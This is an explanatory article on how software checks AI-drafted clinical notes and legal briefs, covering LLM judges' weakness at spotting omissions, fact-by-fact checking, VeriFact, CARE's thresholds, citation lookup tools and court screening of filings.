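| A quotation calling exclusion a drastic remedy (Case D) | The words are in the dissent | Reading around the quotation |
| An appeals court reversed on similar facts (Case E) | The court affirmed | Support step |
| The witness testified that the report was ready in May | She testified that it was due in May | Opening the trial transcript |
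| (Nothing) | A binding decision goes against the client | New legal research |

Looking up the five citations might take five minutes and would catch one of the five false statements. If checking each quotation takes another two minutes and reading each of the four real opinions takes ten, the full cite-check takes about 50 minutes and catches four. Catching the fifth requires checking the trial transcript. The lawyer can't save time by checking only the riskiest lines, as the doctor did, because Rule 11 applies to the whole page and the other side can look up the same cases.

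## Checks made by software

Software can make many of the same comparisons for a few cents. A program can look up every citation in a brief. An LLM judge, a language model that reads a source and a draft and reports errors in the draft, can compare a whole note with its transcript. The usefulness of such a check depends on how many errors it finds and how many false alarms it raises, meaning correct documents or statements that it flags as wrong.

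### Why LLM judges miss omissions

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues planted errors in clinical notes and tested LLM judges on them. They first had models list the facts in each transcript and repair the clinician's note until it contained all of them. They then built 500 pairs of notes, each with a repaired note and a copy containing one error. The copy was missing a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered statement in 202. The main results come from 495 of these pairs.

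Removing a fact from a note was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of the attempts to remove every mention of a fact, 44% failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

The team tried eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model, that combined three choices: whether the judge looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of 10, and whether it ran once or eight times. A design earned one point for each pair in which it rated the flawed note lower and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 0.5. Ties were common. One design rated the flawed note lower in only 27% of the omission pairs but tied on 63%, for an average of 0.585.

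The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The omission scores are close to guessing, even though the judge had rated a complete version of the same note.

The results were worse when there was no complete version to compare with, as is the case in ordinary use. The best of the designs that gave a score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. One yes-or-no design flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the complete ones. False content was easier to detect. On a separate set of medical texts with errors that physicians had labelled, one of the designs found 51.3% of the faulty texts at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

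Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the judge can check an invented allergy against the transcript, but has no sentence to check when an allergy is missing. Changing the instructions didn't solve this. Their company, Composo, had instructed the judge in its own product that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line reduced the share of omissions the judge found from 16.4% to 13.1%, and adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The judge also flagged 12.1% of the complete notes under all three wordings.

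The results depend partly on the model. A Gemini model showed the same gap between detecting false content and detecting missing content, but one simple design using it flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. Newer models may do better.

### Turning an omission into a list of questions

The remedy is to give the judge something specific to look for. The first version works in four steps:

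1. A model reads the transcript without seeing the note and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model takes each fact in turn and checks whether the note contains it.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

If a patient mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, the third step checks whether the note records it, which is much easier than checking whether anything is missing.

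The list accounts for only part of the improvement. On a subset of the pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. It reached 0.63 when its prompt included the list of facts but it still gave one overall score, and 0.79 when it was asked about each fact separately.

The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions in this subset. At the same false-alarm rate, a rule that flagged notes containing too small a share of the facts caught only 7.6%, because one missing fact out of 38 barely changes the share. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. Extending the critical-fact rule to supporting facts caught many more omissions across the full set, but it also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes.

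The second version came from a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the ones that score better. It also lists the facts and then checks each one, but within a single prompt. The prompt works only if the model can reason before it answers. The model then gives most complete notes 10 out of 10, so the rule is to flag any note that scores lower.

| | Fact-by-fact version | Single-prompt version |
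|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the clinician sees | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 for one run |

The single-prompt rates count a note as flagged when at least two of three runs flagged it, so achieving them costs more than a single run. The fact-by-fact version costs more but shows the clinician what to look for. It also needs a separate judge for false content, because an invented examination doesn't remove any fact from the note.

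Both versions fail when a fact missing from one part of the note appears in another. For example, a scribe might leave a penicillin allergy out of the allergy list, but the plan mentions avoiding penicillin "because of her allergy". The check passes the note because the fact is in it. Of the benchmark's 57 omissions of this kind, the fact-by-fact version caught none and the single prompt caught four (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

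Passing such a note is often reasonable, because in more than half of these cases the remaining mention was in the assessment and plan, which doctors read most carefully. But a pharmacist who opens only the allergy list would miss the allergy. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The benchmark may favour the researchers' methods, because they also built it by listing facts. A physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact version and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which had given which answer, the physician sided with the fact-by-fact version every time. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the physician helped to design the study.

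### What the rates mean for a thousand notes

In the UC Davis pilot, physicians reported omissions in 18% of their drafts. At that rate, 180 of 1,000 notes would have an omission. The single prompt would flag about 66 of those 180 (36.9%) and miss 114. It would also flag about 51 of the 820 notes without omissions (6.2%), so 44% of its flags would be false alarms.

There is evidence that the benchmark rates behind these figures don't hold in practice. Fox and colleagues ran both versions on 261 notes from their audit of three commercial scribes, of which 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error. Both versions flagged far more notes than before. The single prompt's threshold failed because only 55.8% of the notes with no confirmed error scored a perfect 10, compared with at least 90% of the complete notes in the benchmark.

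The table applies each set of rates to the same 1,000 notes.

| Version and source of its rates | Faulty notes flagged | Faulty notes missed | Sound notes flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact by fact, benchmark | 44 | 136 | 22 | 67% |
| Single prompt, benchmark | 66 | 114 | 51 | 56% |
| Fact by fact, commercial scribes' notes | 93 | 87 | 184 | 34% |
| Single prompt, commercial scribes' notes | 153 | 27 | 362 | 30% |
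| Single prompt, commercial scribes' notes, new threshold | 58 | 122 | 43 | 57% |

The number of false alarms on the commercial notes is probably overstated, because the audit used a strict standard and may have cleared some notes that had real omissions. When the fact-by-fact version flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it named that omission about three-quarters of the time.

A hospital would therefore have to set its own threshold, using a sample of its notes that people had already checked. It would also have to consider how long each flag takes to resolve. If a clinician needs two minutes to check a named fact, the 66 flags in the first row would take a little over two hours. A bare score takes longer to check, because the clinician has to search the whole transcript for an omission that may not exist.

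### Checking a draft against the patient's record

An LLM judge can also check a draft against the patient's existing record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a draft into short statements, searches the record for up to 50 facts relevant to each one, and gives those facts to a judge. The judge marks the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed.

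In one example, an AI wrote in a summary that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The patient did have septic shock, but the nurses wrote in their notes that the tube was for a procedure. VeriFact marked the statement as not supported. A doctor could easily have accepted it, because septic shock is a common reason for a breathing tube.

To test the system, three clinicians labelled each statement in summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by the original doctors and some by a language model. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) gives the final number of statements as 13,070. Fox and colleagues report that the best version of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries. In the 2025 preprint, individual clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%.

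High agreement doesn't show that the system catches most false statements. If 90% of the statements in a summary are true, a checker that approves everything will agree with a perfect reviewer 90% of the time. False statements are also the hardest for people to judge. When at least one clinician marked a statement in an AI-written summary as not supported, overall agreement was about a third. Part of that drop occurs because choosing statements this way picks out the disagreements, but the "correct" answers for false statements are still less certain.

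The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the first round of labelling, or almost two and a half minutes per label. No hospital could spare the staff time to check every note that way, which is the main argument for using software despite its mistakes.

VeriFact does not look for omissions, and it treats the record as true. If a doctor copied an old diagnosis forward and a colleague later ruled it out, VeriFact can still find support for the false diagnosis in the earlier notes. The record also can't confirm what happened at today's visit, so checking a scribe's note would require the transcript as well. An examination carried out in silence would appear in neither the record nor the transcript.

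### Separate alarms for false and missing content

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built one detector for false statements and another for omissions. The hospital chooses how many missed errors it will accept. The first detector scores how well the source supports each sentence in the draft and flags those with low scores. The second scores each source sentence for importance and for whether the draft covers it, then shows the clinician the sentences that seem important but are missing from the draft.

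The hospital sets the thresholds using a sample of documents with known errors. For false statements, CARE chooses the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of documents in the sample, R is the share of them with at least one false sentence that goes unflagged, and α is the risk the hospital accepts. Suppose n is 86 and α is 15%. The threshold may then leave an unflagged false sentence in up to 12 of the 86 documents, because (12 + 1)/87 is 14.9%. One more would bring the total to 16.1%. The guarantee is an average over documents, and it holds only if later documents resemble the sample.

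CARE sets the omission detector's importance and coverage thresholds together. When the team instead set the importance threshold first and then added a fixed test for coverage, the system failed to show 36.5% of the omissions in notes of doctor–patient conversations, above the 15% limit.

With both thresholds set properly, CARE flagged 87.5% of the false sentences in these notes and showed 88.7% of the omissions. These rates are much higher than those Fox and colleagues report, but CARE also raised many more false alarms. It flagged 3.7 sentences in an average note, of which only about one was false. It also showed about 15 sentences from the conversation, of which about five were real omissions. For long hospital discharge summaries, it showed 236 source sentences per document, and checking that many is almost as much work as reading the whole record.

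GPT-5 supplied most of the labels for these tests, and a smaller model from the same family did the scoring, so the two may miss the same errors. Clinicians labelled a smaller set of 46 documents, and CARE flagged 88% of the sentences the clinicians considered false.

Much of the difficulty is deciding what is important. *OmitEHR* (2026) trains a model on what clinicians chose to include in past hospital summaries, instead of having a general model judge importance each time. The trained model identified important facts better than LLM judges did. However, it will also learn clinicians' bad habits, so it may treat useful information as unimportant if they routinely leave it out.

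Software can also repair the note. Hossain and colleagues had a model list the medical concepts in a transcript, find those missing from the draft and add a sentence about each. This raised the AI draft's coverage of the clinician's own note by up to 7.08 percentage points. But the repair could introduce new errors, because the software gives the model only the first two passages that mention each missing concept. If a doctor proposes a splint and later withdraws the idea, those passages might not include the withdrawal. A clinician should therefore review the note after the repair, just as a lawyer should review a brief after its final revision.

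### Looking up a citation

Software can attempt all three steps of a cite-check, but it is most reliable at confirming that a case exists and least reliable at judging whether the case supports the claim.

Software checks whether a cited case exists by searching a database. Citation Lookup, a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project, opens the case for a given citation. It handles one citation at a time, but Hicks explains that developers can use a related service to check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in the database. The service flags any it can't find.

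A program may flag a real case because the citation has a typo or the database does not include the decision. It can also miss a false citation if it searches only for the number. The Westlaw number in the false *Tinch* citation belonged to a different case, so that search would find a real decision. The program, or the person using it, also has to compare the case names.

A chatbot is not a substitute for a database when checking whether a case is real. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested models on about 24,000 tasks built from 1,000 real US court opinions, without letting them search. Even the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 at recovering or completing the correct citation. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced confident false answers but did not eliminate them.

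A citation lookup will pass a real case even if the brief misstates its holding, as it would have passed *United States v. Washington* in Steven Howe's brief. The lookup compares only the case's name, volume and page with a database and does not check the brief's description of the ruling.

A lookup also cannot test claims about trial testimony, such as those in Oscar Sandoval's murder appeal. A system like VeriFact could in principle use the trial transcript as its source and mark testimony from an invented witness as not addressed. No one seems to have published a test of this, although the lawyers and the court usually have the transcript.

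A citator tracks how later courts have treated a decision and can show that it is no longer good law. Commercial databases have had citators for decades, and Free Law Project is building a free one. Hicks also describes AI-written briefs that gave up points the client didn't need to concede or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief could be correct, so only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice the problem.

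### Quotations and holdings

To check a quotation, a program finds the opinion and searches its text for the quoted words. This should expose most of the false quotations in *Fletcher*, including those that state the law correctly, because the program checks only the wording. It has to allow for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes, or it will flag accurate quotations. It will also pass a quotation from a dissent unless it can identify which part of the opinion the words come from. Published figures on how well this works for real filings are hard to find.

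Checking whether a case supports the text that cites it requires a language model, because the program has to interpret both the brief and the opinion. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a free tool, Mellea-LRC, that extracts a document's citations, checks that each case is real and then checks whether it supports the text. The team tried it on 26 court filings that contained false citations. It can process a document in about eight minutes, much faster than a person could read the cases. But the announcement doesn't report how many errors it found or how many correct citations it flagged, so a lawyer can't tell how reliable it is.

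*Citation Grounding*, a study of Ukrainian law, took citations from 2,244 court decisions, corrupted them in four ways, and trained a small model to prefer the originals. The model told correct citations from corrupted ones with 98.5% accuracy. The test probably used the same four kinds of corruption as the training, which makes the result less impressive. A chatbot's mistakes may be different, and a brief doesn't come with a correct version of each citation for comparison.

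Damien Charlotin's PelAIkan, which flagged errors in the *Mendez* brief after the judge had ruled, has no published accuracy figures either. Charlotin told AFP in June 2026 that he could not guarantee that his checker would make no mistakes. He said that lawyers still have to adapt their checks to the case.

In the fictional one-page argument from the previous section, a lookup would catch the invented Case B, and a quotation search would catch the altered wording from Case C. A good support checker might flag that Case D's words came from a dissent and that the court in Case E had affirmed. None of these tools would find the misreported testimony or the binding decision that the draft left out. The lawyer would save time by running the lookup and the quotation search first, but would still have to read the four real cases.

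### Screening by courts

Courts could run a lookup on every brief as it arrives, but it is unclear how many do. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, now makes filers responsible for having a human review every filing that uses AI. The rule doesn't depend on software, but the court will have trouble enforcing it against filers who don't admit to using AI.

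Automatic screening would avoid that problem because it checks every citation the same way, whoever or whatever wrote it. Its main difficulty would be false alarms. Suppose a court receives 1,000 sound briefs with 20 citations each, and the database fails to recognise 1% of real citations. The chance that a brief passes unflagged is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the system would wrongly flag about 180 briefs. This would be manageable if a clerk only had to look up one citation in each, but unfair if the system rejected the briefs automatically. People representing themselves would find it hardest to challenge a rejection.

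A court that screened only for invented cases would miss less obvious errors. Filers might take a successful submission as proof that their citations were correct, even though nobody had checked what the cases decided.

### Whether a clean report makes readers careless

The same worry applies to anyone who reads a draft after software has approved it. In the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, students were far more likely to miss an event if they had a computer aid that failed to flag it. A clinician who sees no warning on a note could also stop looking for errors.

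The most direct evidence on AI drafts is more reassuring. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians carry out 75 reviews of AI summaries, about half of them with CARE's flags. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without the flags and highlighted 60.3% themselves when they had them. In the reviews with flags, the clinicians and the software together identified 79.0%. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way. The clinicians also found omissions that CARE had missed, so they had not stopped searching.

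But the increase from 50.4% to 60.3% could be due to chance, and the three clinicians may have been more careful in the study than they would be at work. The flags also did little to improve the final text. Clinicians edited flagged and unflagged false sentences at similar rates, and an automated check found similar improvements in the edited summaries with and without CARE. The study also didn't test the effect of a clean report, because CARE usually flags something, which gives clinicians a reason to keep reading.

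The better clinicians check notes unaided, the less carelessness it takes to cancel the software's benefit. If they correct all 66 of the 180 notes with omissions that the single prompt flags, 114 remain. Clinicians who would have found half of the omissions unaided would have missed 90, so to do equally well with the software they must find at least 24 of the remaining 114, or 21%. Clinicians who would have found only a quarter unaided, as in the experiment with draft messages, would have missed 135. The software would then reduce the number of missed omissions even if they never read an unflagged note.

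This calculation covers only omissions. A clinician who stopped reading unflagged notes would also miss any invented examinations and wrong doses in them, which the omission check isn't designed to find. The clinician would still miss some omissions too. At the benchmark rates, about 13% of the notes that the single prompt passed would have one, compared with 18% of notes before the check.

How the software reports its results may affect what lawyers check. A green tick beside a brief suggests that the brief is correct. With a message such as "all 12 cited cases exist; holdings not checked", the lawyer can see what is left to do. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a message makes lawyers read the cases.
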